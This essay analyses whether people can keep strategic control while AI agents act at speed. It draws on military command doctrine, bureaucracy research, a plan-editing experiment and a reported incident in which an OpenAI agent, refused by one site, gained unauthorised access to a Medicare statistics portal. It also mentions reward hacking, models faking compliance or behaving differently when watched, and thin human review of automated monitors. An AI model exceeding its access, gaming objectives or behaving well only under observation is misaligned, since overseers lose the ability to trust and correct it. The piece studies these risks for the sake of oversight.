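# Whether humans can keep strategy while machines execute tactics at speed

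## The proposal that people set strategy and machines carry it out

Software now sets prices, filters what people post online, proposes targets to armies and runs experiments in AI laboratories, often faster than anyone could approve each step. A common proposal for such systems is that people choose the goals, priorities and limits, and machines make the many quick choices needed to pursue them. This arrangement is usually described in military terms, as people keeping control of strategy while handing tactics to machines.

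People have long divided work this way. Boards, generals and ministers rely on others to carry out their decisions, and a general is still considered in control of an army even though he does not aim the rifles. It is much less clear that this division still works when the subordinate is a machine that makes thousands of decisions in the time its superior takes to read one report.

The proposal appeals first because machines can act faster than people can review their actions. In an article for the Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College give an example from centaur chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. They report that when the human has between thirty and sixty seconds for a move, the human "does not add any value". Someone who must approve every move at that pace either slows the machine down or approves moves without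 properly checking them. Setting goals seems to avoid this problem. A shopkeeper can write a rule against selling below cost in a minute, and it then covers every sale, however fast the sales come.

Many people also say they want something like this division. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant was asked about nine of 45 possible tasks for an AI agent, which ranged from finding recipes to giving support in emotional distress. In free-text answers, they often favoured letting the AI do large parts of a task while a human kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The tasks were hypothetical, though, and the participants' wish for the final say is not evidence that they could exercise it.

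### The proposal in armies, firms and AI laboratories

The War College writers, who speak for themselves and not for the Army, give the military version of the proposal. They call people directing machines a centaur, after the creature with a human head on a horse's body, and machines directing people a minotaur, after the one with a bull's head on a human body. They expect speed to push armies toward the minotaur, and they grant that this may be appropriate at the tactical level and at the operational level of whole campaigns. At the strategic level they want human judgement to remain central, because replacing a general with a machine would raise moral questions that data cannot fully measure. They also see a difficulty with this division, because they think faster war makes even a single squad's actions potentially strategic.

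Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, had already worked out a procedure they call "human command and machine control". The commander devises an overall approach, then gives a control system tasks and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The system identifies the units still in communication, the commander chooses which of them it may use, and the system drafts a plan for the commander to review. Clark and his co-authors expect commanders to examine such plans closely at first and to accept them more readily as the tools build up a good record. In the three wargames they ran, players tended to accept the plans without much question from the start. *Mosaic Warfare* attributes this to the simplified stand-in for the control system, which could not model or simulate outcomes. The games are therefore weak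 evidence about real commanders, but they do suggest that people can accept a system's plans before its record justifies doing so.

Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) states the proposal plainly for firms, saying that people do less of the tactical, step-by-step work and that the need for them to set direction, define standards and evaluate outcomes grows. Microsoft describes a progression in which a worker first writes with occasional help from AI, then edits AI drafts, then hands over whole tasks with a specification, and finally designs a system of many AI agents that run in parallel and refer exceptions back. Microsoft sells the tools for reaching this last stage, but does not recommend it for every process. A year earlier, its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* had described a last phase in which humans set direction for agents that run entire business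 processes, and check in as needed. That arrangement depends heavily on someone knowing when a check is needed.

AI laboratories apply the idea to their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, sketches three futures. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify. In the third, which lies between these, machines do most of the work of AI development while humans still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the third as the likely next stage, and says that in engineering, people already need to supply only the goal, not the method. OpenAI described the same division of work in September 2026, saying that its people still choose what the research should aim at and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to enlarge, halt or release a system.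 Fortune (2026), which reported that statement, also reported the company's claim that experiments per researcher were at their highest level since it began counting in January 2025. These are the companies' own accounts, which the record of their research may or may not support.

The reasons behind these statements differ, which affects how long the division could last. Anthropic argues mostly from ability. It says people are better at choosing which problems matter, "for now", and raises the possibility that this judgement is one more skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. On that reasoning, the case for human strategy weakens as models improve. The War College argument rests more on morality and on who should answer for a war. Better machines do not remove that reason, but they may make it harder to act on, since a person can have the right to set the goals of a process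 and still be unable to follow what the process is doing.

### The terms, in a shop

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone else decides, and should be the one setting the strategy. An agent is a person or AI system that carries out the principal's instructions. If a woman owns a shop with 2,000 products and software sets her prices, she is the principal. The software is an agent, as was the clerk who used to change her price labels, but "AI agent" refers only to the software.

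Her strategy is the goals, priorities and limits that guide other choices. She wants to keep her regular customers, would give up some profit to do so, and will not sell below cost. Tactics are the case-by-case choices an agent makes to carry out the strategy, such as pricing a saucepan at £24.50 on Tuesday afternoon.

Her stated policy is the strategy she has written down or announced, which is to put regulars first and sell nothing below cost. The policy in effect is the rule that describes the decisions actually made. Suppose the software, set to raise revenue within her limits, detects that people who come back every week are less likely to compare prices elsewhere, and so charges them three per cent more. Nothing sells below cost, and no single price looks odd. But the policy in effect is now that loyal customers pay extra, which nobody decided on and which is close to the opposite of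 what she wanted.

An AI agent can also fail in ways that are much easier to see. Wheeler and colleagues mention a trial in which a language model ran a small store for a month, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into unwarranted discounts. An owner can find such failures in the accounts, but in the example of the loyal customers the accounts may look better than before.

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. The agent has motives of its own, and may withhold information or act against the principal's intent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that most present AI agents probably have no hidden agenda of this sort, though it acknowledges experiments in which models hid abilities or faked compliance. An imperfect objective is enough to cause trouble. The shop's software pursues revenue, as it was built to do,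 but revenue is not quite what the owner cares about. The paper also distinguishes fine-grained requests from coarse ones, which the agent must break down further. The proposal depends on coarse requests because they save the principal time, but every coarse request leaves some decisions to the agent.

### Genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence*, his book about machines far more capable than people. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a "sovereign" acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. The guide counts even an AI that simply works in an office as a sovereign. People who want to divide strategy from tactics want a genie, but the commands they have in mind are standing ones. "Keep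 my prices competitive until I tell you otherwise" is a single command, and a genie that follows it may make millions of decisions before it waits for another. In the meantime it works much as a sovereign would. Bostrom thought the line between the two was a fine one, and the guide suggests looking at how much ongoing say humans have in what an AI does, which is a matter of degree. Whether the proposal produces a genie or a sovereign therefore depends a good deal on how often someone gives a new command and how much each command settles.

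### Three conditions for having kept strategy

A principal can have formal authority and sign every plan without setting the strategy. Three conditions should hold before we say that she has kept control of it.

1. Her choices change what happens. Had she chosen a different goal or limit, the decisions would have come out differently.
2. She understands enough to choose well, by her own lights, among the goals and limits open to her.
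3. She would notice if the decisions departed from the strategy she chose.

The shop shows how one of these can be present without the others. Say the software has a setting that runs from "profit" to "loyalty". If the owner moves it and next month's prices are the same as they would have been anyway, the setting does nothing. If the prices do change, she may still have no idea what the software treats as loyalty, and so not know what she is choosing. She might also understand her trade and choose well in January, but have no way of finding out that by June the software had drifted from her choice.

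The condition asks only for enough understanding to choose well. Asking for more would seem too strict, since ministers have never understood everything their departments do, and we do not usually conclude that they set no policy. The owner can set strategy without knowing how the software forecasts demand, but she does need to know that pushing for revenue may mean charging her regulars more, because she would have wanted to decide that herself.

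People must be able to notice a problem if one arises, so a year in which they notice none proves little. The guide to Bostrom's chapter shows why asking the machine for a preview may not be enough. A preview must leave out most of a complicated future, so it helps when the AI can roughly predict which features might bother the principal and point them out. If its model of her values is wrong in ways it cannot detect, the preview will probably omit what she would have objected to. So an owner who relies on the software's own summaries is in a weaker position than one who sometimes asks her customers what they paid.

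### How speed multiplies the decisions between reviews

The number of decisions an agent takes between two reviews is its rate multiplied by the time between them:

N = r × T

Suppose the clerk changed 40 prices a day and the owner reviewed his work once a week. The clerk would make 280 decisions between reviews. The software reconsiders all 2,000 prices every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. If leaving a price alone counts as a decision, the software makes 288,000 decisions a day and 2,016,000 between weekly reviews.

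If she spends two hours on each weekly review, at 30 seconds a price, she can check 240 prices. That is 86 per cent of the prices the clerk sets in a week and about one in 8,400 of those the software sets. For the software to make only 280 decisions between reviews, she would have to start a new review every 84 seconds, but checking 280 prices takes two hours and twenty minutes.

A random sample will still catch common faults. If one price in a hundred departs from her strategy, the chance that 240 random prices include at least one departure is 1 − 0.99^240, or about 91 per cent. If one in a thousand departs, the chance falls to about 21 per cent, even though there would be some 2,000 departures that week. These figures assume that she would recognise a departure when she saw it, but she would not in the case of the loyal customers, because that pattern appears only when someone compares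 what different people paid for the same thing.

A defender of the proposal can fairly reply that the person setting strategy was never supposed to read individual prices. The software can automatically check a limit such as "nothing below cost", and can do so for two million decisions as easily as for 280. For the rest, she can watch overall figures such as margins, complaints and how many regulars come back. This works for whatever she can write down as a check or has thought to measure, but she can't tell from the average margin which customers are paying it.

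Human attention is the main constraint on this proposal. Tomašev and colleagues relate it to the span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or error. In Anthropic's middle scenario, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would be answerable for what 100 to 1,000 people produce now. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck there. The guide to Bostrom's chapter points out that checking in once a day may cause little delay, but understanding and approving every decision could be very slow, and AI systems under close oversight may then lose out to more autonomous ones. That competition would give companies a reason to review their systems less often.

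## Writing instructions that leave the strategy intact

The shop owner can rule out selling below cost in one line, but she can't foresee everything her software will have to price. Her instructions don't settle the price of a returned saucepan with a dented lid, or of forty glasses a regular customer wants for a wedding, so the software has to decide. If it decides such cases consistently, its pattern of decisions becomes part of the shop's actual pricing policy.

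Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, made this argument about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. He thought their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Their superiors cannot prevent this by writing better instructions. Some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover, and no police officer could carry written directions for every hostile encounter. In other situations the public wants someone to use judgement, such as a teacher who notices what a particular child can do.

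Adding rules can widen the gap. Lipsky describes welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could be expected to follow only the basic ones. Federal civil-rights officers had so many duties and so few resources that they were free to set their own priorities. Setting priorities is part of strategy, so these officers were making strategy, although nobody had decided that they should. In Lipsky's account, people at the top still set the level of benefits and the categories of people who qualify, and some jobs, such as traffic duty, leave little room for discretion.

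### How many cases the instructions miss

Suppose an agent handles one million cases a day, and its instructions settle 98 per cent of them. Its own reading settles the rest:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20,000 cases a day

A clerk who handled 40 cases a day would meet fewer than one a day that the same instructions did not settle, and could go and ask about it. If the AI agent asked about all 20,000 of its unsettled cases, answering them at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. Instructions that settled 99.9 per cent of cases would leave 1,000, which one person could answer in a little over eight hours. Better drafting would therefore save a lot of work, although the last cases are likely to be the ones nobody thought of. The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises gaps in the instructions, but it will not ask about a case that it wrongly treats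 as covered by a rule.

Five hundred clerks would fill the gaps in an instruction differently, some leniently and some strictly. A single AI system is more likely to fill similar gaps the same way. This can be fairer, because people in the same position get the same answer, but a slight bias in how the system interprets "regular customer" will then affect thousands of decisions.

### Discretion moves to the designers

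*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how automation changed this kind of discretion in Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision, and after a new law in 1986 no official looked at an application unless the student objected.

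Automation stopped officials from looking out of the window for cars, which was a real gain. But much of their discretion had passed to the system's designers, who chose definitions, gave vague legal terms a precise meaning and decided which databases to connect. The designers built one interpretation of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected it. Politicians had approved the spending and the changes in regulations along the way, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted the transformation.

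Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied it to organisations that use data science to plan how they intervene. Language models complicate the argument further because a designer no longer has to choose a meaning for "fair" in order to turn it into a formula. The designer can write "treat regular customers fairly" and leave the model to interpret it case by case, as happens when a platform writes its moderation policy as a prompt. Some of the discretion then stays with the machine, and nobody may have written down the meaning it applies to customers.

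### Mission command

Mission command is the most developed practice armies have for acting on incomplete instructions, which they have long had to do. The commander briefly states the purpose and the desired end state, together called the intent, and subordinates choose their own methods. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century. Helmuth von Moltke, one of its generals, wanted commanders on a vast battlefield to follow general directives instead of detailed orders.

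Suppose a company is ordered to hold a bridge so that a division can cross on Thursday, and a flood destroys the bridge on Wednesday. The soldiers can look for another crossing if they know the purpose of the order, but an order only to hold the bridge would now be useless. Before the company sets out, its captain briefs back to the commander by restating the task and its purpose in his own words and explaining how he plans to carry it out. The commander can then correct any misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

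This works only if commander and subordinate have had the same training, trust each other and have time to ask questions. An AI agent partly meets the first condition, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and will usually interpret "hold the bridge" as people intend it. But it has not spent years on exercises with this commander, and it may not retain yesterday's correction unless someone stores it and supplies it again.

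The commander needs to know how far to trust the agent's judgement, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. The agent also has to be willing to question an order, which they expect it may be reluctant to do because models tend to please the people they work for and to follow instructions. They use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that an AI agent should be able to step outside that zone and query a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context. Present agents seem to do this poorly.

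An AI agent can write a question in a second, but it must then wait for a person to answer. Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, accepts that waiting for guidance will sometimes be fine, but thinks it a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond quickly on their own. A language model can restate any order fluently, so a fluent briefing back is weak evidence that it would read an unforeseen case as the commander would. The commander would probably learn more by asking the model to decide a few awkward cases in advance.

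AI could strengthen mission command by giving a lieutenant analysis that only headquarters used to have. He could then act on the commander's intent with less need to ask, even after losing contact. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that the same technology will weaken mission command, because senior leaders who can see what a squad sees may start to direct the squad themselves.

Payne doubts that commanders have enough attention to micromanage on that scale. He expects the harm to come instead from machines acting too fast for the commander to manage how they interpret his intent. These are all forecasts, and they could come true together. A general might interfere in the one engagement he is watching while machines settle a thousand others by their own reading of his orders. When there are very many decisions, Payne's worry seems more serious, because only interference takes up human time.

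### Objectives, rules and purposes

Someone who instructs a machine can give it a number to raise, rules to follow or a purpose in plain language. A number is attractive because it leaves no gaps. Software told to raise the shop's revenue can rank any two prices for any product, including products the owner has never thought about. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways such an objective can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the designers give the system an incomplete objective, as in the case of the loyal customers. In reward hacking, the system raises its score through a loophole that defeats the designers' intent. The score looks good in both cases, so the owner will find the failure only in something she was not measuring, perhaps when her regulars stop coming.

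Detailed rules are more likely to fail visibly. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, a camera recorded the speed, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed the reduction. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity. The driver knows what happened to him and can point to the rule responsible, but he still needs someone to hear his complaint, and the collection agency at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances the software does not cover, and public access to the decision trees. Rules that contradict each other fail less visibly, because the agent can follow one, ignore another and still cite a rule for every decision.

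A purpose stated in plain language handles unforeseen cases best, but it also leaves the most to the agent's interpretation. Payne points to a deeper difficulty: people often discover their goals only as events unfold. The shop owner may not know that she objects to charging regulars more until she sees it happen, so she can't put that preference in her instructions beforehand. This kind of failure is hard to spot from single decisions, since each may have a reasonable explanation. She would have to compare many decisions, or decide some cases herself before looking at what the agent did.

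A sensible principal would probably combine the three. She could set a few hard limits, state a purpose for cases the limits don't cover, and watch some numbers without telling the machine to maximise them. She would also have to say which takes priority when they conflict.

### An experiment with plans that people could edit

An AI agent can show its plan before acting, much as a captain briefs a plan back to a commander, so that a person can correct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps. The 248 participants worked through six everyday tasks with an AI agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded. The banks, airlines and repair services were simulated. Three tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a correct one.

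The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the percentage of correct results in each group.

| Task | First plan | Could change neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
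| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

He and colleagues expected that involving people at each stage would improve both the results and people's sense of when to trust the agent. The data supported none of their four hypotheses. Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the plan had put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. Even there, most people who could have fixed the plan did not. On the alarm task, people who could edit the plan made a good one worse. Checking actions clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, because the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request and some participants caught it.

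People also trusted plans that looked orderly. Among those who could not edit, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each of the three flawed plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." These figures slightly overstate how often trust was misplaced, because the researchers counted it as misplaced whenever a plan fell short of their top rating. The credit card plan fell short but still led to the right result 78 per cent of the time without human help. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because it never worked unedited and at least 80 per cent of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

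The model was so old that its success rates tell us little about present agents. The participants were also paid strangers working on someone else's request, whereas a commander who hears a briefing back knows why he gave the order. The human tendency to accept a tidy plan may still carry over, and newer models write tidier plans. In the study by He and colleagues, involvement in execution brought steadier benefits than involvement in planning. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to set direction and machines to do the rest, because checking individual actions is part of the work they hoped to hand over.

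### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal software training who ran the development of a healthcare platform. AI agents wrote the code for scheduling, payroll and note-taking, and other agents reviewed it. She described each feature she wanted, approved or revised the proposed approach, and tried the result in a private test version. Nothing reached the live platform without her explicit approval, and the coding agents had no access to its data.

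She dealt with the problem of shared training by keeping a rulebook, which the main coding agent reread at the start of every session. Agents could propose lessons to add, but she decided which ones to keep. She therefore controlled both the changes that went live and the standing instructions for later work, while leaving nearly all the technical choices to machines. This worked well for pages she could open and try, but she had to rely on software to check whether a backup was usable.

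Some of that software misled her. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without a warning, and a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. She began testing her checks by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the check failed. Judged by the conditions set out earlier, her choices did change what happened, but she could not count on noticing when the hidden parts of the system departed from what she had asked for.

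Ferris and Bonilla rely on two interviews with her and six months of project records. They do not claim that her method reduced defects or made the platform secure, and they note that the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. In the most damaging incident, a monitor that could act without her approval misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure, repeatedly tried to repair it, and disrupted the platform.

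## Finding single actions with strategic consequences

A principal can lose control of events through one bad decision by an agent, even after thousands of sensible ones. Soldiers use the term "strategic corporal" for a low-ranking soldier whose single action can change the course of a whole operation. The term comes from General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, who explained it in *The Strategic Corporal* (Krulak, 1999) with a story about Marines guarding food supplies in an African city during a civil war.

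Corporal Hernandez leads a squad at a roadblock. Within about half an hour, a crowd starts throwing stones, a relief helicopter crashes a few streets away, and one armed faction runs toward the wreck. A rival faction then drives up to his barricade, followed by a film crew. Hernandez's rules of engagement treat anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile, and the men at the barricade are waving theirs, so he could probably justify opening fire. Instead, he keeps his lookout on the roof, warns the neighbouring unit about the faction heading for the crash, and waits for his lieutenant. The lieutenant arrives with more Marines and a local mediator, who calms the crowd.

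Krulak concluded that a whole operation may depend on decisions, good or bad, made at the lowest level, because young Marines would often work far from senior officers, in front of cameras, and foreigners would see them as symbols of American policy. The story is invented, and its hero chooses well, so it illustrates the argument without proving it. It also shows why good rules may not be enough. A machine that applied the rules of engagement literally might have fired, and an inquiry could then have found that it had obeyed its instructions.

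### Abu Ghraib

Between October and December 2003, American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq abused detainees and photographed the abuse. In January 2004 another soldier gave a disc of the pictures to army investigators. The military announced an investigation within days, but few people noticed. On 28 April the American network CBS broadcast the photographs. The following week President Bush said publicly that he was sorry, and his defence secretary had to answer for the abuse before Congress.

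In *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (2015), Thomas Feltey, an American army officer, examined Abu Ghraib and three atrocities by American soldiers in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. He concluded that low-level incidents alone do not change the outcome of a conflict, but errors of policy do. Franklin Annis discusses Feltey's work in Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited* and considers Abu Ghraib the only one of the four cases with a significant strategic effect. He adds that remarkably few incidents in Iraq had one, even though cheap cameras were everywhere.

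Abu Ghraib itself partly supports Feltey. A US Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the abuse was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own, and pointed to harsh interrogation techniques that senior officials had approved. But Feltey's standard is strict. An act can lose a government allies and public trust without deciding who wins, and whoever sets the strategy would still want to prevent it.

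### How an act becomes strategic afterwards

The abuse at Abu Ghraib became a crisis for the American government in late April 2004, when the public saw the pictures, though it was no worse then than in January. British military doctrine from the same year, which Feltey quotes, warned that media reports of even a corporal's comments could lead to statements by ministers.

Other people also have to guess what an act was meant to achieve. In Krulak's story, the American commander had met the warlords in advance and told them when Marines would shoot. Without that warning, a faction under fire would have had to guess whether a frightened squad had acted alone or the Americans had joined the other side. A wrong guess may lead an adversary to retaliate, or an ally to withdraw its support, over a policy that nobody adopted.

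The act can also raise the question of who is legally responsible. An army can court-martial a corporal, but if an AI agent does the same thing, lawyers must look for a person or company to hold responsible. If they find none, a government may write a new law. Each of these effects depends on what people do afterward, so it is hard to judge the act's importance while it is happening.

### The chance of at least one rare event

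Annis's observation that such incidents are rare is more comforting for an army than for a developer whose machines act far more often. Let p be the chance that any one action has strategic consequences, and N the number of actions. The chance that a given action has none is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that all N have none is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one strategic event is:

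1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p, but suppose it is one in ten million. An organisation that takes 10,000 actions a year then has a 0.1 per cent chance of such an event in any year, while a group of AI agents that takes 10 million has a 63 per cent chance. To reduce the agents' risk to 0.1 per cent, p would have to be about a thousand times smaller, or one in ten billion.

Ten million actions is not many for current systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would pass 10 million in under six hours.

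But some actions are far more dangerous than others. The shop's software makes about 105 million pricing decisions a year, and hardly any of them could start a crisis. An agent that can reach other organisations' computers is more dangerous even if it acts less often. A developer can therefore lower the total risk by limiting where agents may act, even without improving their judgement.

### Why copies of one model fail together

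The formula assumes that failures are independent of one another, which is roughly true for ten thousand soldiers. But copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so they tend to fail in the same way, just as they tend to fill gaps in their instructions in the same way.

Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes a strategic event once in every 100,000 actions, and that without the flaw it never causes one. The average risk per action is still one in ten million, but the chance of at least one event over 10 million actions falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the model has the flaw, however, it will cause about 100 events on average over those actions.

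Correlation therefore makes a bad year less likely but much worse. A government might accept that one strange incident was an accident, but a hundred in a few weeks could look like a deliberate campaign. Real copies are less uniform than this, because they receive different tasks and their output is partly random. Even so, a developer can learn far more about the other copies from a first incident than a general can learn about his other corporals from one corporal's mistake. The developer has good reason to search the other copies' past actions, and one repair can reach all of them.

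### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent researching public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology based on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

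OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, almost fourteen weeks after it happened.

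Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", and the government set up a task force and a forensic investigation. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

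On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of the government's review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he promised mandatory reporting of such incidents and a regulator able to impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, and the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from doing harm.

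One agent's search for health statistics led to a breach that probably hastened the creation of a regulator, but the policy was already forming. Albanese had announced an AI office earlier in the year, and in an August survey, before the public knew of the breach, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. It also mattered that the portal belonged to Medicare, which Australians value and trust.

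Much of the anger was about the delay, for which people were responsible. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that Kwon told the inquiry staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They had about four weeks between recording the incident and sending the email but still missed the breach's political meaning.

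The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents. A shared flaw could explain this cluster, but so could independent failures. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if each run independently had a one in ten million chance of causing an incident, every billion runs would produce about 100. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know which models were involved and whether they went wrong in similar ways.

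### Training the corporal or reaching for the long screwdriver

Krulak responded to the danger by preparing corporals for it. The Marine Corps added ten days to its boot camp, taught more history and ethics, and drilled recruits in tactical decisions, according to Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018). It also added the Crucible, a 54-hour exercise in which recruits short of food and sleep have to rely on one another. Krulak wanted to end micromanagement and give junior leaders the "freedom to fail".

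There is little evidence that this training works. Annis points out that the soldiers at Abu Ghraib belonged to an army unit without the preparation Krulak recommended, but Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005. In *Equipping Our Strategic Corporal for 21st Century Warfare*, Paul Kennedy, a Marine lieutenant colonel, wrote that he thought the Corps was not producing the corporal Krulak had described, and called the corporal it did produce "poorly recruited, insufficiently trained and educated". Better training may well reduce p, but nobody seems to have shown by how much.

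The other classic response is closer control from above. Soldiers complain of the "long screwdriver" when a senior leader bypasses everyone in between to adjust what a junior is doing. Payne notes that Churchill already liked to do this. Feltey says that fear of the strategic corporal led senior officers to take decisions away from their juniors, and Annis describes each level of command adding its own restrictions. Payne suspects that subordinates cause some of the harm themselves by avoiding the best course of action because someone may be watching.

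Training is in one way easier with machines, because a developer can train one model and copy it. But every copy also has whatever flaws the training failed to correct. It is harder to give machines the freedom to fail. Marines go through the Crucible on a training ground, whereas OpenAI's agent had internet access during its evaluation, so its failure reached a real government. Hernandez succeeded mostly by showing restraint and telling others what he knew. A developer could try to train an agent to act similarly, stopping and reporting when a system refuses it access. It is much harder to establish whether the agent would still do this in a situation unlike those in training.

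Closer control could mean requiring human approval for certain work. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give military systems more latitude in gathering intelligence but require immediate human approval for choosing and engaging targets. They accept the delay for the sake of better judgement. This seems sensible for weapons, but the Medicare agent was gathering information, which they would supervise less. A rule based on the act as well as the task would have worked better here. It could let an agent read public statistics freely but require approval before it tried to get past a refusal.

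OpenAI has since built something like its own long screwdriver. Kwon said the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on August and September, but the warning still came after the hack.

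People can do very little of this watching themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Most of the control therefore passes to other AI systems, which may share the blind spots of the agents they watch. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it is watched gives its developer false reassurance.

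### Whether a list drawn up in advance could catch them

A principal could try to list dangerous actions in advance and have people check them, but recognising such actions may seem to depend on hindsight. Before June 2026, nobody would have listed research into medical spending among the tasks that might lead to a new regulator. If OpenAI's staff could not see the importance of the breach even with the record in front of them, a list written months earlier might seem useless. Payne's point that people often discover their goals only as events unfold strengthens this objection, because a principal cannot list threats to a goal she does not yet know she has.

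The objection is right about particular acts, but a list can name kinds of act. Pistillo and colleagues, discussing decisions in AI companies, define one useful kind as decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. A government or company could add the use of force, the treatment of prisoners, and entry into someone else's computer system without permission. Such a list would have covered both Abu Ghraib and the Medicare breach. The US Army already prohibited the abuse of prisoners, so the failure at Abu Ghraib was one of enforcement. Two famous cases are weak evidence, though, because acts that cause an outcry tend to break a rule people already hold.

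If a list flagged one action in 10,000 and included 90 per cent of the strategic ones, people would have to check 1,000 of 10 million actions a year, or about three a day. If they stopped every strategic action they checked, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, again assuming independence. If they recognised only half of these, it would fall to about 42 per cent. The Medicare case suggests that reviewers need political as well as technical knowledge.

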